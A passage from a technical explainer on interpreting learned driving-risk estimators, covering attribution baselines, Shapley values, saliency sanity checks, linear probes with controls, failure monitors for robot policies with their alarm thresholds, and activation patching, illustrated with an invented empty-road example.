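| Patch | Share, empty-road model | Brightness on the map | Share, second model | Brightness on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted arrow | 0.012 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Kerb | 0.006 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Hedge | 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Total | 0.020 | | 0.60 | |

The two maps are identical. An engineer who sees the arrow highlighted may conclude that the model has learned a shortcut from road markings, which would be right for the second model and almost irrelevant for the first. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) rescaled the maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* in a similar way. They noted that a map usually can't display the total, and argued that this doesn't affect how people perceive the maps. That may be so, but the total is what an investigator of an unsupported estimate needs most.

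With a blank image and the instruction "straight on" as the baseline, the model's output is 0.10, which leaves 0.70 to divide. The Shapley value of the route is the average of 0.78 − 0.10 and 0.80 − 0.12, or 0.68. For the image it is the average of 0.12 − 0.10 and 0.80 − 0.78, or 0.02. The full account is then:

0.80 = 0.10 (baseline) + 0.68 (route) + 0.02 (image)

This reveals the dominant context input. The earlier baseline could not, because an input that equals its baseline value always receives a share of zero. The calculation needs only the four runs in the two-by-two table. Integrated gradients would be awkward here because it needs scores for instructions partway between "straight on" and "left", and no such instructions exist.

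Anyone who publishes an attribution for a risk score should therefore report the baseline, the model's output for it, and the unscaled total of the shares. They should also total the positive and negative shares separately. A total of 0.02 could come from +0.30 on the arrow and −0.28 on the empty lane. The model would then be using the image, but two large effects would nearly cancel.

### Choosing the baseline

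Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has a score near zero, so that the shares add up to nearly the whole output. Black images meet both conditions in object recognition. In a risk estimator the conditions can conflict, because a model that has learned an 80% base rate for left turns should give a high score when it has no evidence. An engineer could look for an image with a score near zero, but it would probably contain signs of low risk, and the attribution map would then partly reflect those signs.

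With a black baseline, the factor x_i − x′_i is zero for every black pixel, so integrated gradients assigns nothing to a pedestrian's black coat at night, however much the coat affects the score. Pixel shares are also a poor guide when a score is high because something is absent. That case calls for tests of the network's internal features.

Using a sample of real images as baselines avoids some of these problems. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows the matching form of completeness for many baselines, in which the shares add up to the actual score minus the average baseline score. Suppose the investigator uses a large sample of recorded left turns from the invented data. A sound estimator reports 0.44 for the 18% of turns with an empty view and about 0.88 for the rest, an average of 0.80. Its shares for the empty road therefore add up to 0.44 − 0.80, or −0.36. If the invented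 model reports 0.80 for every left turn, its shares add up to zero.

That zero means the model has treated this junction like an average left turn, so the high score comes from what it learned about left turns in training. Some unfamiliar inputs remain, though, because the steps between two photographs are blends of both.

### SafeDQN: attribution for a driving-risk estimator

Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022), in *How to Learn from Risk*, applied integrated gradients to a learned estimator of collision risk. Their planner, SafeDQN, learned by trial and error in simulated traffic. One small network estimated the utility of each action, such as changing lane or choosing a target speed, and a separate network estimated its risk:

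Q_C = expected value of Σ_t γᵗ c_t

Here c_t is 1 if the car crashes at step t and 0 otherwise. The factor γ, set at 0.99, makes later crashes count slightly less, so a crash that is certain to happen in ten steps scores about 0.90. The planner chose actions by combining risk and utility, using a weight that rose during training whenever crashes exceeded a set limit. With separate networks, an engineer can tell whether the planner avoided an action because it was dangerous or because it was slow.

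The researchers then chose a threshold for "high risk" and calculated recall, the proportion of crashes that the network had scored as high risk, and precision, the proportion of high-risk scores that were followed by a crash.

| Task | Recall | Precision | Planner's crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0% |
| Right turn | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Roundabout | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0% |
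| Highway merge | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0% |
| Highway driving | 0.86 | 0.21 | 18% |
| Highway split | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0% |

In highway driving, about four in five high-risk scores were not followed by a crash. Schmidt and colleagues interpret low precision as severe overestimation of the risk of safe actions, and at a precision of 0.21 the error is systematic. Despite this overestimation, the planner still crashed in 18% of test runs.

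The test counted a crash only if it happened at the next step, so a correct warning of a crash three steps away counted as a false alarm. This rule probably doesn't explain the whole problem, because it also applied to the other five tasks, where precision was at least 0.88. The researchers also took their test cases from the past experience that the networks trained on, so the figures may overstate the estimator's performance.

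To explain the estimates, the team summed the risk of all available actions and attributed the total to the inputs, using a vector of zeros as the baseline. Five numbers described each nearby car: two for its relative position and one each for speed, angle and distance. The team added the shares attributed to these numbers to get one figure per car, which they displayed as a colour around the car. In many of the trained planners, the cars with the largest figures were close by or might cross the planner's path, as one would hope. The team also found that small variations in the inputs had a fairly large effect on both risk and utility, and left fixing this to future work.

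The attributions don't explain the overestimation in highway driving. The study reports neither the risk network's output for the zero vector nor the total of the shares. If that output was high, the network may have overestimated risk regardless of traffic. If it was low, the network gave too much weight to particular inputs, perhaps particular cars. These faults need different repairs, and running the network once more, on the zero vector, would have helped to tell them apart.

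Even that run would need careful interpretation, because it isn't clear what scene the zero vector describes. The team scaled every input to lie between −1 and 1, so a relative position of zero may mean a car in the same place as the planner's own, rather than no car. Summing over the actions also loses information, because a car that makes braking more dangerous and accelerating less dangerous can appear unimportant.

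### Heat maps from randomised networks

A map can look sensible and still depend little on the model. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for this. In one, they replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputed the map each time. In the other, they trained a new network until it had memorised shuffled training labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change in both tests.

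Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps barely changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines without any training.

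In the integrated gradients map for a test picture of a bird, the outline remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the shares became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers changed. The outline persists because the formula multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline, which copies the picture into the map. Displays that show only the size of each share omit the signs, which are the part of the result that depends on the network.

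This affects how much evidence a plausible medical heat map provides. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The shares were concentrated on retinal lesions, positive around the edges and negative inside, and the researchers concluded that the network focuses on lesion boundaries. But an untrained network's map might also pick out the lesions' visible outlines. Comparing the signs of the shares on the two maps would be a better test. Lotfinia and colleagues' tests with blacked-out chest X-rays suggest that a map's agreement with a specialist does not prove that the model relies on the highlighted region either.

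*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the tests themselves, arguing that the choice of task can distort the outcome. On images built with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The paper concludes that passing is too weak a requirement to separate good methods from bad ones. Passing or failing on one task is therefore weaker evidence about a method's quality.

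More recent work changes the network instead of the attribution method. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier built so that its output can be traced to patches of the image, and its maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised the weights. This approach helps with new models, but a network already in a car would have to be replaced. A randomisation test also wouldn't detect the fault in the empty-road case, because the map of the 0.02 might depend entirely on the trained weights and still pass.

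### What a share implies about changing an input

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that raising an input with a positive share does not always raise the score, and that an input with a share of zero can still affect it.

In a model with a single input, completeness fixes that input's share at F(x) − F(x′), which depends on the score at only two points. If two models have the same scores at those points, the input gets the same share in both, even if one model is flat around x and the other climbs steeply there.

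The theorem extends this to many inputs. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a model's score is flat or rising near the actual input, and has only the share to go on. Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of recognising a rising model, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of recognising a flat one. For every method that is complete and linear, a group that includes integrated gradients and SHAP,

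specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Random guessing does just as well. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's share depends only on its own function. The result requires a class of models, such as neural networks, whose outputs can change sharply away from the input, and a baseline that isn't confined to the input's immediate neighbourhood.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution methods may do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each and varying single inputs by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The networks were small and the image tests concerned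 single pixels, so the results are weaker evidence about large image regions in a modern driving model.

The theorem does not affect the total. The 0.02 in the empty-road case is the difference between two scores that anyone can check, and it is still a valid comparison with a blank image. But the investigator can't infer whether a slightly fainter arrow would lower the risk.

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to change the input and run the model again, many times if necessary. They give a formula for how often n random changes to one input will reveal that the model is sensitive to it:

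sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest change in score that matters, δ is the range over which the input varies, and L is the fastest rate at which the score can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. For ten pixels varied together, the researchers estimate that a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this approach suits a few chosen inputs or objects better than a whole image. A route instruction with three possible values takes only three runs.

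### Shapley values and irrelevant inputs

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, make a different objection. They show that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one even when the calculation is exact. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give an example with two inputs. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its scores are:

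| Input A | Input B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

When both inputs are 1, the score to explain is 0.75. The score is 0.75 whenever A is 1, whatever the value of B, so A = 1 is enough to determine the score. The Shapley calculation averages the score over both values of any input not yet known. The average is 0.625 with neither input known, 0.75 with only A known, 0.875 with only B known, and 0.75 with both known.

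- A: ½ × (0.75 − 0.625) + ½ × (0.75 − 0.875) = 0
- B: ½ × (0.875 − 0.625) + ½ × (0.75 − 0.75) = 0.125

A receives nothing, even though it determines the score, and B receives the whole difference. Using a fixed baseline doesn't solve this problem. If both inputs are 0 in the baseline, A receives 0.25 and B receives 0.50. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant input can even receive the largest share.

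The criticism depends largely on what "irrelevant" means. These critics call an input relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of inputs that fixes the output, while the usual Shapley value measures shifts in an average. B shifts the average when A is unknown, so a defender can say that the Shapley value correctly measures something different from what the critics call relevance. *Null importance* (2026) supports this reading. It shows that what a zero share means depends entirely on the choice of v(S), and that an input that adds no predictive information to the full model can still receive a nonzero share because it helps when another input is missing.

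Someone investigating an unsupported estimate usually wants to know whether the camera changes the score when the model already has every other input. The removal test measures this directly as v(all inputs) − v(all inputs except the camera). The Shapley value averages this difference with others computed when the route or the motion history is missing.

Marques-Silva and colleagues blame the standard choice of v(S), not Shapley's formula. They propose a replacement based on logical explanations, which identify sets of inputs that are enough to determine the output, and a practical way to estimate the new values. Their experimental results are preliminary. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the criticism to models with numerical outputs, including risk estimators, and notes that the SHAP tool is still growing in popularity. Investigators should therefore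 check which definition of v(S) their software uses before they interpret an attribution of zero.

### Correlated inputs and retrained models

Attribution is also harder when inputs usually occur together, because a model can learn to rely on either one. Cars slow down before left turns, so a risk estimator could get much the same information from the route instruction or from the motion history. Retraining with a different random seed may change which of them gets the larger share of the estimate.

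In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report unstable rankings of this kind in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also prove that no ranking of correlated inputs can at once reflect each individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. They propose training at least 25 models and averaging the shares, which reduced reversals to below 1% and left equally useful inputs tied. The work is a preprint by independent researchers. Most of its experiments use boosted decision trees on tabular data, so the percentages may not apply to driving networks.

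The average describes what a training procedure tends to produce, but the investigator needs to know why one particular model made a car brake. If that model relies on the route and a retrained copy would rely on the motion history, the attribution to the route is still correct for the incident. But it may not hold after the next software update, even if the update leaves every risk score almost unchanged.

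## Probing: finding out whether the network has registered a hazard

An attribution method can show that a hedge raised the risk score, but not whether the network represented the hedge as a person. To find that out, an investigator has to look at the network's activations. Because these carry no labels, the investigator trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts from one layer's activations whether a chosen fact is true, such as "a pedestrian is ahead". Training the probe does not change the driving model.

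### Building a pedestrian probe

The probe should test for a fact that people can label without argument, such as "a pedestrian is ahead". "The scene is dangerous" is unsuitable because a probe trained on danger labels could learn the same shortcut as the risk score.

The investigator then collects images that differ only in that fact. If pedestrians appear mostly in city pictures, a probe can score well by recognising cities. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues avoided this in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) by using the CARLA driving simulator to render the same scenes with and without a pedestrian. They made 500 images of each kind at each of six distances, from 5 to 50 metres.

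Next, the investigator runs the model on every image and saves the activations. An image-processing layer usually produces one list of numbers for each patch of the image, but a simple probe takes a single list, so Theodoridis and colleagues averaged over the patches. Because averaging discards position, they also averaged the two sides of the image separately and joined the results for facts that involve left and right.

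The probe is a linear classifier:

ã = (a − μ) / s

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · ã + b))

Here a is the list of activations, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of each activation over the training images. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and p is the estimated probability that a pedestrian is present. The weights define a direction in activation space, and p rises as the activations move along it. The rule is deliberately linear because a more powerful classifier might itself detect the pedestrian from raw image detail that the driving model had merely passed along.

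The test images should come from places not used to train the probe. For most facts, Theodoridis and colleagues trained on eight simulated towns, chose the training settings on a ninth and tested on a tenth. They repeated this at every layer, which shows where in the network a fact becomes readable and where it is lost. An investigator who reports only the best layer should choose it before looking at the test images, since one of several dozen layers may do well by luck. The study's test sets were small. With 100 images, an observed accuracy of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 83% to 94%.

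### Random labels and untrained networks

High accuracy can come from the probe's own capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their probes read grammatical categories from a language model's activations. For the control, they gave every distinct word a random category, which it kept in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe on these meaningless labels. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

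selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

If the pedestrian probe in the invented empty-road case is right on 96% of test images and its control on 55%, its selectivity is the difference, 41 percentage points. When selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe found the fact in the activations or learned a pattern of its own. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for grammatical categories were more selective than small multi-layer networks of similar accuracy.

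An investigator could adapt the control to road images by giving each stretch of road a random label. The control test would need new pictures of the same stretches. If it used unfamiliar roads, no probe could predict the random labels, so every control would score 50% and selectivity would just be the accuracy minus 50 percentage points.

Labels can also be shuffled within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an internal state from a language model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognising position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled labels only among states from the same position. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores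 higher than a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5. On average, AUROC was higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones by 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. The equivalent for a pedestrian probe is to shuffle labels among images with the same distance and weather.

Selectivity can mislead too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random word labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't encode random labels. If activations identify each word clearly, a probe can look up that word's random label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) similarly objects that the best model for such a control task is a pure memoriser.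 *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a complicated rule then scores worse, even if it is accurate.

Another control uses an untrained copy of the network, with the same layers but random weights. Random layers preserve much of the image, so a linear probe may detect a person-sized dark shape in their output. If the hypothetical probe scores 70% on the untrained copy, only the other 26 points of its 96% reflect anything the driving model learned.

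### The reading at the empty junction

In the invented empty-road case, the pedestrian probe reads 0.03 while the risk score is 0.80.

A probe's reading depends on the mix of images used to train it. Suppose a well-calibrated probe was trained on equal numbers of images with and without pedestrians, but pedestrians appear in only 5% of real frames. A reading of 0.03 means odds of 0.03 / 0.97, or about 0.031. Multiplying these by the prior odds for real frames, 0.05 / 0.95 or about 0.053, gives odds of about 0.0016, which is a probability of about 0.2%. By the same correction, a reading of 0.97 corresponds to a probability of only 63%, so investigators should expect some high readings from frames without pedestrians.

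If the probe had read 0.97 at the empty junction, the investigator would suspect a perception error. The network might have registered a shadow or a signpost as a pedestrian, and the raw sensor data would show whether the error was already present in the input. A low reading with a high risk score suggests that the score came from the context inputs or from regularities learned in training. This is consistent with the replay tests, in which the route instruction affected the score far more than the image did.

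The reading of 0.03 rules out very little by itself. The network might have registered a cyclist, an oncoming car or a bus that blocks the view, and each of those needs its own probe. The pedestrian probe might also fail at this junction, for example because of the light. To test the probe, the investigator can edit a pedestrian into the recorded frame at several distances and see whether the reading rises. If it doesn't, the 0.03 is not evidence about whether the network registered a pedestrian.

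### What small driving models encode

Theodoridis and colleagues probed vision-language models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, because the computers in cars can't run larger ones. Three were general-purpose models (Ovis2.5, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL), two were versions of VST, which was trained for spatial reasoning, and one, DriveFusionQA, was fine-tuned for driving. Each has a vision encoder that processes the image, a projector that converts the result, and a language model that combines it with the question.

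The researchers corrected accuracy for guessing:

a′ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the observed accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing. A probe that is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no fact therefore scores 80%. The results were broadly similar across the models.

| Fact | Close to the camera | Farther away |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian or traffic barrel is present | Nearly perfect at 5–20 m | Lower at 30–50 m |
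| Number of pedestrians, from 0 to 4 | Good, for example 88% at 10 m in Ovis2.5 | Lower |
| Which of a truck's indicators is on | About 90%, but only from the middle of the language model onwards | Poor from 20 m |
| Direction in which a pedestrian is walking | Poor when averaged over the image, partly readable at 5 m with left and right kept apart | Poor |
| Direction in which a bicycle is moving | Partly readable | Close to guessing from 20 m |

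The indicator result shows why comparing layers is useful. In the vision encoder, probes on averaged activations did little better than guessing. Within one or two middle layers of the language model, their score jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at short distances. But when the team kept the left and right sides of the image separate, probes on two of the vision encoders scored about 85% and 73% at 5 metres. The encoders had preserved the layout without marking which indicator was on, and the language model computed that later. An investigator who had probed only the averaged vision encoder would have wrongly concluded that the model could not detect indicators.

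No such recovery happened for direction of movement. At 5 and 10 metres, the vision encoder of Ovis2.5 retained enough of the layout to tell left from right, but the information was hard to find in the language model. This is a serious gap for risk estimation, because a pedestrian stepping into the road and one stepping out of it look similar but need different risk scores. At 50 km/h, a car covers 20 metres in 1.4 seconds, so there is little time to react once a bicycle's direction becomes readable.

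A pedestrian 30 metres away occupied about 49 by 92 pixels, or 0.2% of the image. The language model made up for some of the information lost with distance. In Ovis2.5, the score for a pedestrian at 50 metres rose by 32% between the first and last language layers, perhaps because the question specified what to look for. A risk estimator that receives no question may not benefit in this way. DriveFusionQA, which was trained for driving, showed the same patterns as the general-purpose models.

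Simulated images are simpler than real ones, so the team also tested the probes on nuScenes photographs of pedestrians about 5 metres away. Depending on the model, probes trained only on simulated images detected whether a pedestrian was present with 81.5% to 97.6% accuracy on 168 photographs. Accuracy at counting pedestrians varied more, from 61.5% to 90.4% on 52 photographs. The team did not run matching tests on real images for the indicators or for direction of movement, on which the probes had already done badly in simulation.

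### Perceptual and cognitive failure

Theodoridis and colleagues also asked the models questions about the same images, such as "Is there a pedestrian ahead?", and compared the answers with probes on the last layer. They call a wrong answer a perceptual failure if the probe can't recover the fact either, and a cognitive failure if it can. The clearest case of cognitive failure was InternVL3.5 at 5 metres. Its accuracy in identifying which of the truck's indicators was on was close to chance, while a probe on its last layer was nearly perfect.

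Perceptual and cognitive failures look the same in the model's output but need different repairs. A perceptual failure might call for a better vision encoder or a higher-resolution camera, while a cognitive failure suggests that training did not teach the model to connect what it encodes with its answers. In a risk estimator, a low score with a pedestrian in the road could result from either failure. If the pedestrian probe also reads low, the network probably lost the information about the pedestrian, but if it reads high, the network registered the pedestrian and the score didn't reflect it.

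"Perceptual failure" here means only that a linear probe failed. An early or middle layer might still contain the fact in a form that a linear probe can't read. A failed probe is stronger evidence at the last layer of these models, because a single linear step turns that layer's activations into the answer, and that step can use only linearly readable information. But a risk estimator may have several layers between the probed activations and its score, and those layers could use information that a linear probe misses.

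### Instructions that robots encode but do not follow

A fact can be easy to read from a network and still have little effect on what the system does. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Encoded but Not in Control* with four robot policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In simulated scenes with several groceries on a table, they changed only the object named in the instruction, such as from ketchup to milk. The robots went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Two of the policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, were also tested on real robots, which went for the original object in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials.

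For those two policies, the team trained linear probes to identify the requested object from the instruction's activations. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, both before and after the policies were fine-tuned for the tasks. The policies therefore still encoded which object was requested, but they rarely acted on it.

The models' behaviour still depended partly on the instruction. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success on the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. Fine-tuning had reorganised the instruction activations, so their main patterns varied more with the scene and less with the requested object. The researchers do not claim that this change caused the failure.

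The probe result is less surprising than it sounds, because the probes read an average over the words of the instruction, which included the object's name. Recovering the name shows only that the network kept it, not that the network linked it to the right object on the table. The simulated set also had only 60 combinations of scene and object, few enough to make a random-label control worthwhile. Probing the part of the policy that produces the movements would be a harder test.

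The behavioural result doesn't depend on the probes, and it limits what any probe reading can establish. In the robots, the scene overrode a context input, while in the empty-road case a context input overrides the scene. A probe can detect the overridden information in both cases, so a high pedestrian reading alongside a high risk score doesn't prove that the pedestrian raised the score. The route instruction might have produced the same score on its own. To find out, the investigator has to change the activations and see whether the score changes.

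### Probes as failure monitors

Engineers also use probes to warn that a robot is about to fail. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that turns a policy's activations into a single score for the likelihood of failure. Its developers trained it on successful and failed runs and tested it on tasks outside the training set. They concluded that the activations contain signs of success and failure shared across tasks.

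Such a monitor is itself a learned risk estimator, and it can learn shortcuts. If training labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, the monitor may learn to recognise the aftermath, such as a bowl that has already fallen. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore discarded everything after the failure when training their monitor, VLA-TuG. Unlike a linear probe, VLA-TuG has 6.6 million parameters and keeps a running memory of the activations.

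A detection counted only if the alarm came no later than the failure, and the score was the detection rate averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A monitor that raised alarms at random would score at most about 20%. On simulated tasks that required an unfamiliar skill, VLA-TuG scored 39.0% and the better of two versions of SAFE scored 30.1%. On unseen tasks with a real robot, the scores were 25.8% and 25.1%, barely better than random alarms.

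Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, avoid the need for examples of failure. They fed 300 successful demonstrations of simulated tasks through π0.5, recorded its activations, and trained a linear probe on them to read how much of the task remained, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The monitor compares this reading with the progress expected at that time:

s = ẑ − (1 − t / T)

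Here ẑ is the probe's reading, t is the time elapsed and T is the average length of the demonstrations. A large positive s means the robot has fallen behind. The researchers tested the monitor on 600 simulated runs that π0.5 carried out itself, half of them failures. They compared it with SAFE, which also received 300 failed runs for training, and with Robometer, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that judges progress from video.

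| Monitor | AUROC, whole runs | AUROC, single moments | Failures caught by halfway | Failures caught by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.909 | 0.788 | 19% | 64% |
| SAFE, current moment only | 0.930 | 0.894 | 8% | 77% |
| SAFE, with running memory | 0.923 | 0.851 | 37% | 72% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.922 | 0.830 | 34% | 72% |

Even with false alarms allowed on 5% of successful runs (last two columns), the progress probe missed 36% of failures. But it needs no failed runs and takes 0.026 milliseconds per reading, compared with 550 for Robometer.

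Some of its success may come from elapsed time alone. The score s rises with t even if ẑ never changes, and runs that never succeed usually last longer than those that do. A monitor that only measured elapsed time might therefore also do well on whole runs, but Bhardwaj and colleagues don't compare their method with one. The activations do make a difference, however. In a further test, the same method scored 0.93 with activations from π0.5, 0.88 with those from the vision-language model that π0.5 is built on, and 0.61 with those from Robometer before fine-tuning.

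On a real robot, the progress probe had an average AUROC of 0.78 for single moments, the highest of the monitors tested. On a coffee-bean pouring task it scored 0.26, much worse than guessing. When the researchers tested it on tasks they had left out of its training, it scored 0.84 on the coffee beans. With only 20 runs per task and swings this large, the figures for single tasks are unreliable.

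### Setting the alarm threshold

A common way to set the threshold is conformal calibration. The engineer records n successful runs, notes the highest score in each and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th score. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it, provided the run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones. A rate of 1% requires at least 99 runs, because with fewer, k would be larger than n.

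This method limits only false alarms, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Podolinsky and colleagues set the threshold to control missed failures as well:

P(false-alarm rate ≤ α and early detection rate ≥ β) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.1, both limits should hold with at least 90% confidence. If no threshold meets both, the procedure returns none, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 test set-ups, depending on the target. When it returned a threshold, both limits always held on familiar tasks, but on unseen tasks the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of cases. Standard conformal calibration always returned a threshold, but met its false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of set-ups on familiar tasks and at most 21% on unseen ones.

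Controlling both rates also makes it possible to state what an alarm means. If π is the share of runs that fail, then

P(failure given an alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

In the experiments, this lower bound ranged from 58% to 71%, but it depends heavily on how often the robot fails. With β = 0.60 and α = 0.15, the bound is 80% if half of all runs fail, but only about 4% if one run in a hundred fails. A monitor that performs well in experiments where failures are common could therefore raise mostly false alarms on a robot that rarely fails.

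All these rates apply to whole runs, and the figures are very different for single readings. A car monitor that takes ten readings a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per reading would mean 360 false alarms an hour before the software combines consecutive readings.

Suppose the software sounds an alarm only after three high readings in a row. If the errors were independent, the chance of three together would be one in a million, or about one false alarm every 28 hours. But consecutive camera frames are nearly identical, so a shadow that causes one false reading will probably cause another. If every error lasted a full second, the 360 false readings an hour would form 36 bursts, and each would still set off the alarm. The rule would also delay every true alarm by 0.2 seconds, or nearly 3 metres at 50 km/h. Anyone who offers a monitor as certification evidence should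 therefore measure false alarms per hour on continuous recordings.

### Monitoring actions instead of activations

Activations may not be the best place to look for signs of failure. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that activations mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, so a monitor can overfit to the scenes it was trained on. Reading them also requires access to the model's internals, which manufacturers may refuse to give.

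ActProbe uses only the planned movements. Most of these policies plan several steps ahead and replan before finishing, so successive plans overlap. ActProbe measures the average squared difference between the old and new plans where they overlap, and the overall size of the planned movement. A small network combines these two numbers over time. A robot that keeps revising its plan or makes unusually large corrections gets a higher failure score.

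Using only the first quarter of a run, ActProbe separated failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.758, which was 0.046 higher than the best version of SAFE. Its lead on unseen tasks was 0.09. On a real robot, ActProbe judged 6 of 12 runs correctly on one task and 5 of 12 on another, compared with 2 and 3 for SAFE. Random guessing would get about 6 right on each task.

Other teams' results are mixed. When Podolinsky and colleagues tested ActProbe, both versions of SAFE outperformed it in all ten simulated comparisons, but some of the tasks were different, and alarms were counted up to the moment of failure instead of over the first quarter of the run. In simulated tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, another monitor that reads only actions scored 0.800 for single moments on unseen tasks. This was about the same as the progress probe (0.794) but below the best version of SAFE (0.866).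 The evidence does not yet show which source of information is better for unfamiliar tasks.

Monitoring actions can miss an unsupported estimate. In the hypothetical empty-road case, the score stays near 0.80 and the car keeps waiting. Its successive plans agree and its movements are small, so neither of ActProbe's signals would likely reveal a fault.

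## Changing internal features to find what causes the estimate

An investigator can test whether the risk score depends on a feature a probe has detected by overwriting some activations partway through a run and letting the later layers finish the calculation. This requires write access to the running network, so testing a commercial car usually needs the manufacturer's cooperation.

### Activation patching

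Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations in one run with those from a run on a different input. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation, among other names (Heimersheim and Nanda, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024). *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The investigator runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces one layer's activations at one word with those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the copied activations were enough to cause the shift.

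In the invented empty-road case, the two runs share the same image and motion history and differ only in the route instruction:

1. Run the model with "straight on". The score is 0.12. Save the activations of a middle layer.
2. Run it with "left". The score is 0.80.
3. Run it with "left" again, but overwrite the middle layer with the saved activations. The score is 0.20.

The patch lowers the score by 0.60, out of a possible 0.68:

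share = (0.80 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.12) = 0.60 / 0.68 = 88%

Most of the route instruction's effect on the score therefore passes through this layer. The share depends on the scale used to measure the effect, and is 82% in log-odds.

The missing 12% means that some of the route information bypasses the patched layer. If each layer received only the previous layer's output, copying a whole layer would reproduce the score of 0.12 exactly, rather than giving 0.20. The invented planner might, for example, also feed the instruction directly into its scoring stage. Path patching, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes as an extension of the method, can test this by replacing only what passes along a chosen connection.

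A large effect from patching near the end of a network is weak evidence about what causes the estimate, because copying the last layer transfers the whole score, whatever caused it. Investigators therefore repeat the patch at many layers and positions, looking for a small set of activations that makes a large difference.

The result also needs controls. Copying activations from another "left" run with the same score should leave the score near 0.80. Adding a random change of the same size should not lower it to 0.20. If it does, the original patch may have lowered the score by disrupting the network. The investigator can also copy the "left" activations into the "straight on" run. A rise from 0.12 towards 0.80 would show that those activations are enough to produce the high score.

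Patching can explain only a difference between two runs, so patching between the invented model's real-image and blank-image runs could explain only the 0.02 difference in its estimates.

### Zero and mean ablation

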